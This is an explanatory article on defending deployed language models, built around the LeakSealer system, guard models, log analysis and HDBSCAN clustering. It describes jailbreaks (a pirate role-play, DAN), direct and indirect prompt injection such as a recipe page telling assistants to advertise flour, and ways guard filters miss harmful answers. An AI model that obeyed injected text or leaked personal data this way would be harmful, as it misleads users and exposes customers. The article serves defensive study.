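# Defending language model deployments with offline log analysis, human review and a runtime filter, independently of the model

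## Attacks on deployed language models and the two-stage defence

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies now run these models inside help desks, search tools, tutoring services and office software. The company that runs such a service, called the operator, decides which subjects the model may discuss and which documents it can use. Some users try to get round those limits, as do some authors of web pages and e-mails that the model processes. Operators can retrain the model to resist these attacks, or leave it unchanged and build a defence around it.

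One such defence works in two stages. First, the operator groups stored conversations and asks a person to label a small sample. Then a filter learns from those labels and checks each new conversation. *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) describes this design most clearly, and the system it presents has the same name.

### What goes into the model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates a deployment with a financial assistant. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model to be helpful and concise. A user asks for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020. A search program finds ACME's results in a database and adds them to the prompt, and the model replies that net income was $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year before. This search step, called retrieval-augmented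 generation (RAG), lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data. Panebianco and colleagues write the exchange as *a* = M(*q*, *C*), where M is the model, *q* the query, *C* the retrieved context and *a* the answer. An interaction record is the operator's stored copy of the query and answer, with or without the rest of the exchange.

The model receives the system prompt, the query and the documents as one run of text. NIST traces many of these applications' weaknesses to this, since an attacker can put instructions where the model should find only data. Databases have had a similar flaw, SQL injection, for decades. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, summarises the order of precedence that model developers publish, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and retrieved documents have no authority. Models follow this order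 imperfectly, and measurements cited in the survey show that widely used models do not reliably keep instructions and data apart.

### Jailbreaks, injections and leaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a model to produce content its operator forbids. For example, if the operator of a homework tutor has trained its model never to swear, a pupil might get it to swear by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. An early and widely copied jailbreak used the same trick, telling ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now".

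Prompt injection is more about who controls the model than about what the injected text asks for. In the direct form, the user types text that overrides the operator's instructions, for example by telling a translation tool to stop translating and write a limerick. The limerick is harmless, but the operator has lost control of the tool. In the indirect form, the instruction comes from a third party who never talks to the model. For example, a recipe page contains a line telling any AI assistant to praise a certain brand of flour. When a user asks an assistant to summarise the page, the summary ends with an advertisement, which misleads the user, who did nothing wrong. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" for attacks on GPT-3 applications. Greshake and colleagues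 later added "indirect prompt injection", which they judged more dangerous because one planted document can reach any number of users.

The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" have never had settled meanings. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a widely used list of security risks. An older entry, *LLM01*, treated direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, and its successor, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, made jailbreaking one form of injection. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two overlap but neither contains the other. For example, the pirate prompt has no instruction to override when the model has no system prompt, and the limerick breaks no safety rule. Their distinction is the most useful one for interpreting test results. Panebianco and colleagues use "prompt injection" for the whole field but measure it on collections of toxic conversations,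 so their figures apply to forbidden content and hardly at all to hijacked translation tools.

Leakage of personally identifiable information (PII) is a different kind of failure, in which an answer reveals details such as names, addresses or identification numbers when it should not. One question in the test set that Panebianco and colleagues built asks, with no trick in the wording, where Jacquline Fernandez lives. She is an invented person in a database of invented documents, and an answer that gives her address is a leak. NIST also notes that users can sometimes extract private text from a RAG system just by asking for it.

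Panebianco and colleagues also give a formal version. A leak occurs when some personal attribute π appears both in a retrieved document and in the answer, and the privacy risk of the system is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_{\pi} P(\pi \in a \mid q, C)\right].$$

They call R a probability, but a sum over attributes is the expected number of attributes leaked per query, which can exceed 1. For example, an answer that repeats a whole invoice leaks a name, an address and a phone number, and counts three times. The formula also ignores what the user already knew, whereas the person who labelled their data counted an answer as a leak only if it contained more information about someone than the question did. A bigger problem is that nobody has the full list of attributes to sum over, which would let an operator block leaks by matching strings. The operator instead has to generalise from examples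 that a person has judged, and this is the main argument for putting a person in the system.

Panebianco and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send queries, which excludes whoever wrote the recipe page. They include indirect injection in their survey of earlier attacks but do not set out to stop it.

OWASP's 2026 list of security risks for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put injection at the top despite relatively few recorded incidents. Most attempts fail. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from public data sets, including data from two competitions in which only about 2% of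 the distinct submissions achieved their aim. An operator's log may well hold far more failed attacks than successful ones, and the operator must decide whether a failed attempt counts as a violation. Damianakis and Psounis also describe a broad agreement, which OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have voiced since late 2025, that operators can contain prompt injection but cannot solve it.

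### One conversation, two stages

Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers a stranger's question with a customer's home address, which it found in an invoice. The operator's server stores the exchange. When the static stage next runs, a program converts the text to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and a clustering algorithm groups the exchange with other requests for personal details. A reviewer reads a few typical records from the group and marks them as violations. The program applies that label to every record in the group, including the one with the home address, which the reviewer may never have read, and trains a classifier on the labelled records. A week later, another stranger asks for a different customer's phone number. The dynamic stage runs the classifier on the query and the model's draft answer, and the operator can withhold the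 answer, although the first customer's address has already been disclosed.

LeakSealer's static stage works offline on a batch of past traffic, and its dynamic stage works on traffic as it arrives. The terms have a different meaning in software engineering, where static analysis examines a program's code without running it and dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs.

*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses "static" and "dynamic" in yet another sense. Both of its variants check the incoming prompt before the model answers. Static Model Filtering runs the prompt once through a guard model, which is a language model specially trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Dynamic Agents Filtering gives the prompt to an agent, a model that calls tools in a loop. The agent can extract names, search for known jailbreak phrases or query other classifiers until it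 has enough evidence for a verdict. Either variant then blocks the prompt or puts a short safety report in front of it and passes both to the protected model. An operator chooses one variant rather than running them in sequence, and neither learns from stored conversations.

The agent takes more work per prompt than the one-pass guard and often stops more attacks. On harmful requests disguised with citations, the guard cut the share of attacks that got past DeepSeek-R1 from 75% to 14%, and an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 cut it to 3%. Both defences did much worse against a storytelling attack that unfolds over several turns. On Qwen3-Thinking, the share fell from 100% to 69% with the guard and 54% with the agent. These percentages cover only attack prompts, so they don't measure how often either defence interferes with ordinary use.

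LeakSealer also calls its static stage "forensic" because it reconstructs what users and the model did from records. This stage produces a report that lists each group of conversations with its size and a few keywords. An operator might discover from the report that people use a recipe generator to ask about medicines, or see how the wording of an attack changes from month to month. NIST recommends logging so that an operator who finds an attack in the records can fix the vulnerability or ban the user. LeakSealer can help find the attack, but its algorithm takes in only the text of conversations, so the operator needs other data to link a group of attacks to the people behind it.

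### Scoring a filter

Researchers report the quality of a filter in a few ratios, which a small example can explain. In this example, a filter checks 100 conversations, eight of which are malicious, and raises nine alarms. The malicious share is about the same as in ToxicChat, a public data set on which Panebianco and colleagues tested LeakSealer.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
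|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Safe | 3 | 89 | 92 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 6 of 9, or 0.67. Recall is the share of malicious conversations that the filter catches, 6 of 8, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.75 / (0.67 + 0.75) = 0.71, and is low if either precision or recall is low. The false-positive rate is the share of safe conversations that the filter wrongly flags, 3 of 92, or 3.3%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 95%, only slightly higher than the 92% that a filter would score if it never raised an alarm.

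Many filters give each conversation a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. In the example, a strict threshold might flag four conversations, all malicious, for a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5. A lax one might flag 20 and catch all eight malicious conversations, for a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1.0. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold yields a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarises the filter's performance across all thresholds. The AUPRC is 1 for a filter that ranks every malicious conversation above every safe one, and roughly the share of malicious conversations in the data, 0.08 here, for a filter that scores at random. AUPRC figures from data sets with different shares of attacks are therefore not directly comparable. A classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives a single point on the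 plot instead of a curve.

Precision depends just as heavily on the base rate, the share of conversations that are attacks. Panebianco and colleagues expect this share to be even smaller in real traffic than in ToxicChat. If the same filter screened 100,000 conversations, 100 of them malicious, it would still catch 75 attacks, but at a false-positive rate of 3.3% it would also flag about 3,260 safe conversations. Precision would drop from 0.67 to about 0.02. An operator would therefore most want to know the false-positive rate before switching a filter on. Panebianco and colleagues report precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC, but not this rate.

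### Guard models, LLM judges and the case for something cheaper

LeakSealer began as a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano in December 2024, and the paper followed in August 2025. Operators could already check conversations with two ready-made tools, guard models and LLM judges. A guard model, such as Llama Guard, compares text with a fixed list of harm categories. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives written instructions, a few worked examples and the conversation to check. For comparison, Panebianco and colleagues set up judges that had to give a brief explanation and then a verdict of safe or unsafe. Their worked examples included naming a company's chief executive, labelled safe, and relaying a private e-mail exchange, labelled unsafe.

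Both kinds of check run a language model on every new conversation. Panebianco and colleagues object that adding one doubles the number of inference calls. The number of calls is a rough measure of cost, because a guard with 8 billion parameters, the size they tested, adds much less to the bill of a far larger model than a second call to that model would. Their own filter also runs a model, because it must compute an embedding of each new exchange before a conventional classifier can decide. But the embedding model in their implementation has 400 million parameters, a twentieth of the guard's size, and does not write out an explanation word by word. Their filter therefore plausibly costs less to run than a guard, though the saving is smaller than a doubling of calls suggests.

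NIST also warns that attackers can fool detectors that are themselves language models, and that a single prompt may defeat both the detector and the model it monitors. Panebianco and colleagues put more weight on how well a detector fits the deployment. For example, whether an e-mail address is private depends on whose it is and where the operator has published it. A stock list of harm categories does not contain this information, but a reviewer who works for the operator can supply it through a label.

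## What it means for a defence to be independent of the model

Panebianco and colleagues call LeakSealer "model-agnostic", by which they mean that it works for a defender who can send queries to the protected model and read its answers, but cannot inspect or change the model. This defender might be an outside security company. An operator that runs its own model has more access, but doesn't need it to use LeakSealer.

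LeakSealer cannot work from the defender's own queries alone, because it clusters other people's logged conversations. It also needs a point in the traffic where it can hold back an answer. To recognise leaks, it needs the system prompt and the retrieved documents. All of this is on the operator's own servers, so a company that rents a commercial model can supply it without the vendor's help.

### Defences that need the model itself

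White-box defences work on the model's internals. Panebianco and colleagues give the example of layer-specific editing, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and Zhao and colleagues found that the early ones matter most for recognising harmful prompts. Their method retrains these "safety layers" so that the model responds harmlessly to attacks. Its advantage over a guard model is that it adds no second model call to each conversation. But it requires the model's weights, so an operator cannot use it on a closed commercial model, and it depends on the model's architecture. Panebianco and colleagues left white-box defences out of their experiments, so an operator who has the weights cannot use their results to compare these defences with other kinds.

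*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies defences against indirect prompt injection partly by the access they need. It calls a defence white-box if it requires the ability to access and modify the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs. The great majority of the defences are black-box. The exceptions are methods that fine-tune the model and DefensiveTokens, which adds a few optimised tokens to the model's vocabulary without changing its parameters. Computing those tokens requires the model's gradients, which the provider of a closed model can obtain but its customers cannot. Ji and colleagues describe the provider as adding the tokens, so a closed model can have a white-box defence, but its provider has to build it.

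Some black-box defences rely heavily on the protected model. One that Ji and colleagues describe puts unpredictable markers around the data in each prompt to help the model tell data from instructions. PARDEN, which Panebianco and colleagues discuss, has the model repeat its own answer, in the hope that it will refuse to repeat a harmful one. Both need only the model's ordinary interface, but they give little protection if the model ignores the markers or repeats anything it is given.

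### Attachment, retraining and accuracy

"Model-agnostic" can mean that an operator can attach the defence to any model, that the defence doesn't need retraining when the model changes, or that it is equally accurate on every model.

It is tempting to infer the claims about retraining and accuracy from the claim about attachment. The filter takes in only text, and every language model produces text, so a change of model seems to leave the filter's job unchanged. But the job does change, because a different model gives the filter different answers to judge. Let *F*(*q*, *a*) be the filter's verdict on a query and answer, and *y*(*q*, *a*) the verdict that the operator's reviewer would give. The filter's error rate is

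$$\varepsilon(F, M) = P_{q,\; a \sim M(q, C)}\left[F(q,a) \neq y(q,a)\right].$$

With query-only access, the operator can compute the filter *F* without the weights of the model M. But the filter's error rate still depends on M, because M produces the answers. Replacing M would leave the rate unchanged if the filter agreed with the reviewer on every possible answer, or if its mistakes were equally common among the old and new models' answers. A filter that takes only text may not meet either condition. The operator needs to retrain the filter when its error rate becomes too high, so the need to retrain can also depend on M.

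Panebianco and colleagues claim outright that LeakSealer can be attached to different models. They make a weaker claim about retraining, which is that the operator can update LeakSealer with few resources by clustering recent conversations and asking a person for new labels. They object to white-box methods because those retrain part of the protected model, which takes more resources. They do not claim that LeakSealer is equally accurate on all models, though a reader could easily take "model-agnostic" to imply it.

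### Replacing the model overnight

Suppose the shop whose assistant gave out a customer's address switches to another vendor's model and changes nothing else. LeakSealer's filter still runs, but its classifier was trained on the old model's answers.

The filter first joins the query and answer into one text and computes an embedding. Panebianco and colleagues are inconsistent about where this embedding comes from. Their main text describes embeddings "generated from the LLM", while their appendix names a separate embedding model, stella_en_400M_v5. If the protected model supplied the embeddings, replacing that model would break the filter. Two models generally place the same text at unrelated coordinates, often in vectors of different lengths, so the old classifier would not work on the new embeddings. The defender would also need the protected model's internal values, which are unavailable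 with query-only access. Only the version in the appendix fits the claim to be model-agnostic, because a separate embedding model gives the same text the same embedding before and after the protected model is replaced.

LeakSealer then compresses each embedding from 1,024 numbers to 50, keeping the directions in which the old conversations varied most. The same compression can still be applied to the new model's answers, but it may discard a feature that matters now because it hardly varied in the old log.

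The clusters still describe past conversations correctly, but they may fit conversations with a new model badly. If the old model answered requests for addresses with one line and the new model writes three polite paragraphs, the new exchanges may fall some distance from the old cluster, even though customers are asking for the same things.

The reviewer's labels are the part of the defence least affected by a change of model. A reviewer who marked an exchange as a leak was judging a particular answer, and that answer revealed an address whichever model the shop uses now. But the label does not apply to the same question put to the new model, because the exchange is safe if the new model declines to give the address.

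The classifier still runs, but it may make more mistakes. In the old log, questions about where someone lives were often followed by a leak. Because the question and answer share one embedding, the classifier may have learned to react mainly to the question. It would then flag the new model's refusals, which would annoy customers without protecting anyone. Worse, the new model might disclose an address in a form that was rare in the old log, such as a table of delivery details, and the classifier might let it through.

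A classifier's precision can fall sharply even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The filter in the earlier example had a precision of about 0.02 when 100 of 100,000 conversations were malicious. Suppose the old model leaked in all 100, and the new model leaks in only ten of the same attempts. The filter would still raise about 3,300 false alarms but catch only seven or eight leaks, so its precision would fall to about 0.002. The shop would be safer with the new model, even though almost every alarm its reviewers checked would be false.

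Although LeakSealer is independent of the protected model, it depends on several other things, most importantly its embedding model. If the operator upgrades the embedding model, a program has to recompute the stored embeddings and retrain the classifier, even if the assistant has not changed. LeakSealer also uses Llama 3.1 to write the keywords in the static report. Replacing Llama 3.1 would change what a reviewer reads about each group but not the classifier's verdicts, because the classifier does not use the keywords. Finally, LeakSealer depends on the operator's policy. If the shop decides that its staff's e-mail addresses are public, some of the old labels become wrong even if no software has changed.

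### Filters that check only the prompt

An operator could avoid much of this by filtering prompts and ignoring answers. If the filter's task is to decide whether a prompt is an attack, both its verdict and the correct verdict depend on the prompt alone, so the model does not affect the filter's error rate on a given set of prompts. A new model may, however, attract different prompts.

However, a prompt filter cannot detect whether an attack succeeded. Most attempts fail, as the competition data showed, so most of the filter's alarms might be for attacks that the model would have resisted anyway. The filter can also miss leaks that follow from ordinary questions, such as the one about where Jacquline Fernandez lives, because only the answer shows whether anything leaked.

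Attackers also have much more control over the prompt than over the answer. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, examined how far an operator can trust the confidence that guard models attach to their verdicts. They sorted verdicts into bands *B*ₘ by stated confidence, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over all *N* verdicts:

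$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|.$$

A guard that is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts but gets only 60 right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35. On a set of jailbreak attacks, ECE was generally higher when guards judged prompts than when they judged answers. WildGuard classified these prompts best, with an F1 of 0.93, but its ECE was still 0.35. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text than the resulting answers do. If so, an operator who filters only prompts is less affected by a change of model but more vulnerable when attacks change.

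Some filters that are meant to judge answers partly judge the prompts. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every answer with a blank space, and asked guard models whether the answer was safe. A blank space is harmless after any prompt, yet Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and only 16% after unsafe ones. A guard like this might still work fairly well after a change of model, simply because its verdicts depend only to a limited extent on what the model wrote.

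### Accuracy on answers from different models

Liu and colleagues also measured how guard models perform on answers from different models. They grouped the answers in their set of jailbreak attacks by the model that wrote them and scored nine guards on each of the ten groups. The table shows five of the guards, and its second column gives the source of each guard's training answers.

| Guard model | Answers in its training data | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
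|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 0.31 (Llama 2) | 0.89 (Zephyr) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama checkpoints | 0.60 (Llama 2) | 0.91 (Starling) |
| HarmBench-Llama | several models | 0.71 (Llama 2) | 1.00 (Qwen) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | several models | 0.80 (Llama 2) | 1.00 (Qwen) |
| WildGuard | several models | 0.80 (Llama 2) | 0.95 (Zephyr) |

These are large differences for filters that an operator can attach to any of the ten models. But F1 exaggerates them, because it depends on how many of the answers are harmful. A guard with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.90 when half the answers are harmful, and 0.64 when a tenth are. Eight of the nine guards did worst on Llama 2, which is known for refusing often, so its group probably contains few harmful answers. The original Llama Guard had both its lowest F1 (0.44) and its lowest calibration error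 (about 0.11) on Llama 2. These guards' confidence scores are usually high, so a small calibration error suggests that most verdicts were correct. A poor F1 despite mostly correct verdicts is what one would expect if harmful answers were rare.

However, the share of harmful answers cannot explain why guards score differently on the same group. On Llama 2's answers, Aegis-Guard-Defensive scored 0.31 and WildGuard 0.80. Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to training data, since guards trained on several models' answers generalised better. WildGuard is better evidence for this than the two HarmBench classifiers, which had an advantage because their developers had used the same set for validation. This matters for LeakSealer because an operator's log will often contain answers from only one model, and guards trained on that kind of data generalised worst here. An operator who has changed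 models before would therefore benefit from keeping the old logs.

A later experiment, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), removed the problem of unequal shares. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and other institutions collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four models gave to harmful requests, most of them under attack. To compare models, they selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. When the harmful request contained no added trick, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. The researchers call this effect "model shift". It also depended on the attack, so no model was the hardest to judge under every attack.

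The low figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are a poor measure of everyday accuracy, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out easy cases such as plain refusals. The gap between models is more informative, though the preselection may have affected one model's answers more than another's. The experiment also shows the limits of a simple repair, moving the filter's threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the classifier JailJudge ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, which is too close to chance for any threshold to separate the two well.

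Differences in writing style explain part of the effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them unsafe, in other styles. People who labelled the new versions from scratch agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. When the answers read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 unsafe ones, up from six. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six. Llama Guard 3 missed one instead of two, but its false alarms rose from six to nine. Bullet points slightly improved every guard's accuracy. A new model that often writes in a story-like style could therefore cause some filters to miss more unsafe answers without producing any new kind of harm. But style had little effect on Llama Guard 3 here, and its results still varied widely in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

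Some classifiers work nearly as well on models they were not trained on. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) tested this for a different task, telling machine-written text from human writing. It tested a random forest, one of the classifier types that LeakSealer can use, on each of six models after training it without that model's text. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and adding the missing model's text to the training data did not help. A classifier trained only on text from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, worked nearly as well on modern models as classifiers trained on those models' own text. The paper's explanation is that all these models choose words in a way that leaves the same statistical trace. Leaks of personal data may also be similar across models, since an address looks much the same whichever model discloses it. That gives some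 reason to expect LeakSealer's leak filter to transfer better than its filter for toxic conversations, but this is an untested guess.

Ji and colleagues ran the test closest to the overnight swap. They tested defences for agents that use tools such as e-mail or banking software, first with GPT-4o and then with DeepSeek-V3. In one attack, the planted text was written to look like an important message from the user. With no defence, it succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4o and 24% against DeepSeek-V3. LlamaFirewall, which uses a language model to check the agent's behaviour, cut these figures to 4.3% and 3.3%. Task Shield, which uses language models to check whether each tool call serves the user's task, cut them to 2.1% and 11.1%. Among the eight defences with results on both models, Task Shield ranked in the middle against this attack on GPT-4o and last on DeepSeek-V3. Ji and colleagues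 conclude that the broad ranking of types of defence held on both models, but an operator who had chosen Task Shield for its results on GPT-4o would still have been less protected against this attack after the swap. The swap probably also replaced the model that did Task Shield's checking, so it is unclear which change made the defence less effective.

Panebianco and colleagues report no test in which the protected model changed. The answers in ToxicChat come from a public demonstration of one model, Vicuna, and the OpenAI data set consists of single texts with no model answers. For the PII data set, they put each question to their system twice, once with an instruction not to leak personal data and once without. They divided these records at random instead of training the classifier on one set of answers and testing it on the other, which would have been a mild version of changing the model.

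Before changing models, an operator can run a better test that needs only query access. The operator sends stored queries to the new model, along with the documents that originally accompanied them, and asks reviewers to label a sample of the answers. Comparing the filter's recall and false-positive rate on the two models' answers shows how well the filter transfers, without the distortion that affects F1. The test works best for single questions, because in a longer conversation the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers, and an attacker facing the new model would soon try something else.

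## Static analysis: turning stored conversations into groups

LeakSealer's static stage can group only what the operator has stored. Suppose the shop's log contains a stranger's question about where a customer lives and an answer that gives a street and house number. A reviewer who sees only the question and answer cannot tell whether the assistant copied the address from an invoice or made it up. Panebianco and colleagues count an answer as a leak only if the same detail also appears in a retrieved document, so the operator cannot prove the leak without that document. Repeating the search may not recover it, because the shop may have since corrected or deleted the invoice.

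### What to log

To settle such cases, the operator needs a log of the query, the answer, the system prompt and the retrieved documents as they were at the time. It also helps to log the account and the model version. The account shows whether the person who asked for an address was the customer who lives there, and the version lets the operator separate old answers from new ones after the model changes.

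Before LeakSealer, *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* (2024) proposed logging every call an application makes to its model for forensic readiness, which means collecting usable evidence before anyone knows they will need it. The paper also tested 13 language models on reading these logs for attacks in which a prompt leads an application to send a harmful command to its database. Some showed promise, but the results depended on how much text a model could take in at once and how much randomness its settings allowed. In LeakSealer, by contrast, a clustering algorithm processes the whole log and a language model reads only a few representative records.

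Panebianco and colleagues describe each LeakSealer sample as including the system prompt and the retrieved context, but their algorithm computes embeddings from the query and answer alone. The stored invoice can therefore help a reviewer recognise a leak, but it does not affect which conversations are grouped together.

A log is weak evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so an intruder who edits an old record has to recompute every later entry to hide the change. The operator can still detect the edit by keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

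*TALL-Detect* (Swaminathan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) points out that hash chains and append-only storage verify a log's structure but cannot show whether its content makes sense. If a software bug attaches the wrong invoice to a conversation, the chain will preserve the mistake. The paper's system looks for entries that don't fit the rest of the log in meaning, structure or timing, or that conflict with the logs of other systems. It reached F1 scores of about 0.97 and 0.98 on two public collections of computer system logs to which artificial tampering had been added. It would probably do worse on conversations, because customers can write anything, whereas system logs repeat a limited number of message types, which makes an altered entry stand out.

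Storing the retrieved documents also puts customers' privacy at risk. The log keeps every invoice the assistant fetches, including the many from which nothing leaked, so anyone who steals the log gets the customer data without needing prompt injection. Deleting names and addresses before storage would reduce this risk but also destroy the evidence of a leak. As a compromise, the operator can replace each detail with a code and use the same code wherever the detail recurs. Reviewers could still see that the address in the answer matched the one in the invoice, but they may need to know whose address it was to decide whether it was private.

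The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. However, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, and will require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. A shop's assistant would not normally count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act asks for records of events that help to trace risks, which need not include the full text of every conversation. Many operators will therefore have to choose a retention period themselves. A short period protects customers, but if an attack occurs only a few times a month, there may never be enough records of it to form a group.

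### From text to coordinates

LeakSealer joins each query to its answer and passes the result to its embedding model, which returns 1,024 numbers. This embedding reflects the subject of the exchange and, to some extent, its tone and phrasing. It reflects exact strings poorly, so two answers that disclose different phone numbers get nearly the same embedding, which is useful because both are the same kind of leak. However, one embedding represents the entire exchange, so a phone number in the last line of a long, otherwise harmless answer may barely change it. The embedding also contains nothing about who asked the question or when.

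The next step is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the embeddings differ most from one another, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. LeakSealer keeps the first 50 directions and computes

$$z = W^{\top}(x - \bar{x}),$$

where *x* is an embedding, *x̄* is the average embedding in the log, the 50 columns of *W* are the directions, and *z* is the compressed result. Panebianco and colleagues call this list of 50 numbers the conversation's semantic fingerprint.

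PCA keeps the directions in which the data varies most, regardless of the cause. In the shop's log, conversations are likely to differ most by subject, such as deliveries, refunds and product advice. A customer and a fraudster who both ask about a delivery may differ in only a few words, and that difference may be lost with the 974 directions that PCA drops.

A second method, Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP), reduces the 50 numbers to ten. UMAP links each record to its nearest neighbours, then tries to arrange the records in ten dimensions so that linked records stay close together. Neighbours mostly remain neighbours, but the distances between widely separated groups lose much of their meaning. UMAP also sets the scale of distance separately around each record, which evens out some of the difference between crowded and sparse regions. This is a drawback because LeakSealer's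 next step searches for crowded regions. An unusual conversation that stood well apart in the original embeddings may end up at the edge of a cluster, and the operator would not learn that it was unusual.

Panebianco and colleagues use UMAP only in the static stage because, they say, it cannot be applied directly to new data. UMAP's standard software can place new records on an existing map, but only approximately. The dynamic stage's classifier instead uses the 50 numbers from PCA. Groups that look well separated in UMAP's ten dimensions may overlap in those 50, which would make them harder to classify.

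### Finding the dense regions

LeakSealer groups conversations with HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise). HDBSCAN needs only a minimum cluster size and *k*, the number of neighbours it considers when measuring density, so the operator does not have to specify the number of clusters.

The core distance of a record is the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, so it is small in a crowded region and large in an empty one. HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance *d* between two records with the mutual reachability distance,

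$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}.$$

This leaves distances inside crowded regions almost unchanged but pushes isolated records further away, which prevents a single stray record between two groups from joining them.

Suppose the shop's log has only seven records and each fingerprint is a single number, a position on a line. With *k* = 2, the core distances are as follows.

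| Records | Positions | Core distances |
|---|---|---|
| Three requests for other customers' addresses | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Three questions about the customer's own delivery | 10, 11, 12 | 2, 1, 2 |
| A request for a poem about sloths | 40 | 29 |

Neighbouring records within each group of three have a mutual reachability distance of 2. The closest records from the two groups are 8 apart, and the poem is 29 from its nearest neighbour. HDBSCAN starts with everything linked and gradually lowers the maximum link length. The poem separates from the rest when the maximum falls below 29, the two groups separate from each other below 8, and both split into single records below 2.

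HDBSCAN now has to decide whether the log contains one large cluster or two small ones. It measures density as λ, which is 1 divided by the distance limit, and gives each candidate cluster *C* a stability score,

$$S(C) = \sum_{x \in C} \left(\lambda_x - \lambda_{\text{birth}}(C)\right).$$

Here λ_birth is the density at which the cluster first appears, and λₓ is the density at which record *x* leaves it or the cluster breaks up. Each group of three appears at 1/8 and dissolves at 1/2, so it scores 3 × 0.375 = 1.125, and together the two groups score 2.25. The large cluster starts at λ = 0, loses the poem at 1/29 and splits at 1/8, so it scores 0.03 + 6 × 0.125 = 0.78. HDBSCAN therefore keeps the two small clusters and labels the poem an outlier.

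The result would change if the two kinds of question were worded more alike, even if the attackers' aims stayed the same. With the delivery questions at 5, 6 and 7, the gap between the groups would be 3, the small clusters would together score 1.0, and the large one would score 2.03. HDBSCAN would then put the requests for other people's addresses in the same cluster as the ordinary delivery questions. This cluster would cover the whole log, and the standard software keeps such a cluster only if the operator has allowed it.

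LeakSealer then collects every outlier, along with the exemplars, which are records from the densest part of each cluster. In Panebianco et al., the main text also describes a single centroid for each cluster, but the appendix describes using all of HDBSCAN's exemplars. The appendix's version makes more sense for human review because a centroid is an average and may match no real conversation, and a large cluster can have several dense regions that one example would represent badly.

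Finally, Llama 3.1 reads the exemplars and outliers and supplies the keywords for the operator's report. The keywords describe the subject of a conversation but not whether the model refused the request, so a reviewer has to check the record for that.

### Reading a usage map

Panebianco and colleagues published a complete map of the half of ToxicChat set aside for testing. They used UMAP to reduce the records to three dimensions instead of ten so that they could be drawn. The map divides 5,083 records into 22 clusters and 393 outliers. These are the largest clusters and two smaller ones that they single out.

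| Cluster | Records | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2,048 | [redacted], context, details, person, information |
| 18 | 882 | bathroom, mixer, faucet, minimalist, design |
| 12 | 655 | numbers, sequence, trillions, counting, mathematics |
| 11 | 201 | mathematics, geometry, calculus, trigonometry, numbers |
| 14 | 41 | murder, crime, logic, puzzle, riddle |
| 17 | 12 | inclusion, acceptance, furry, community, convention |

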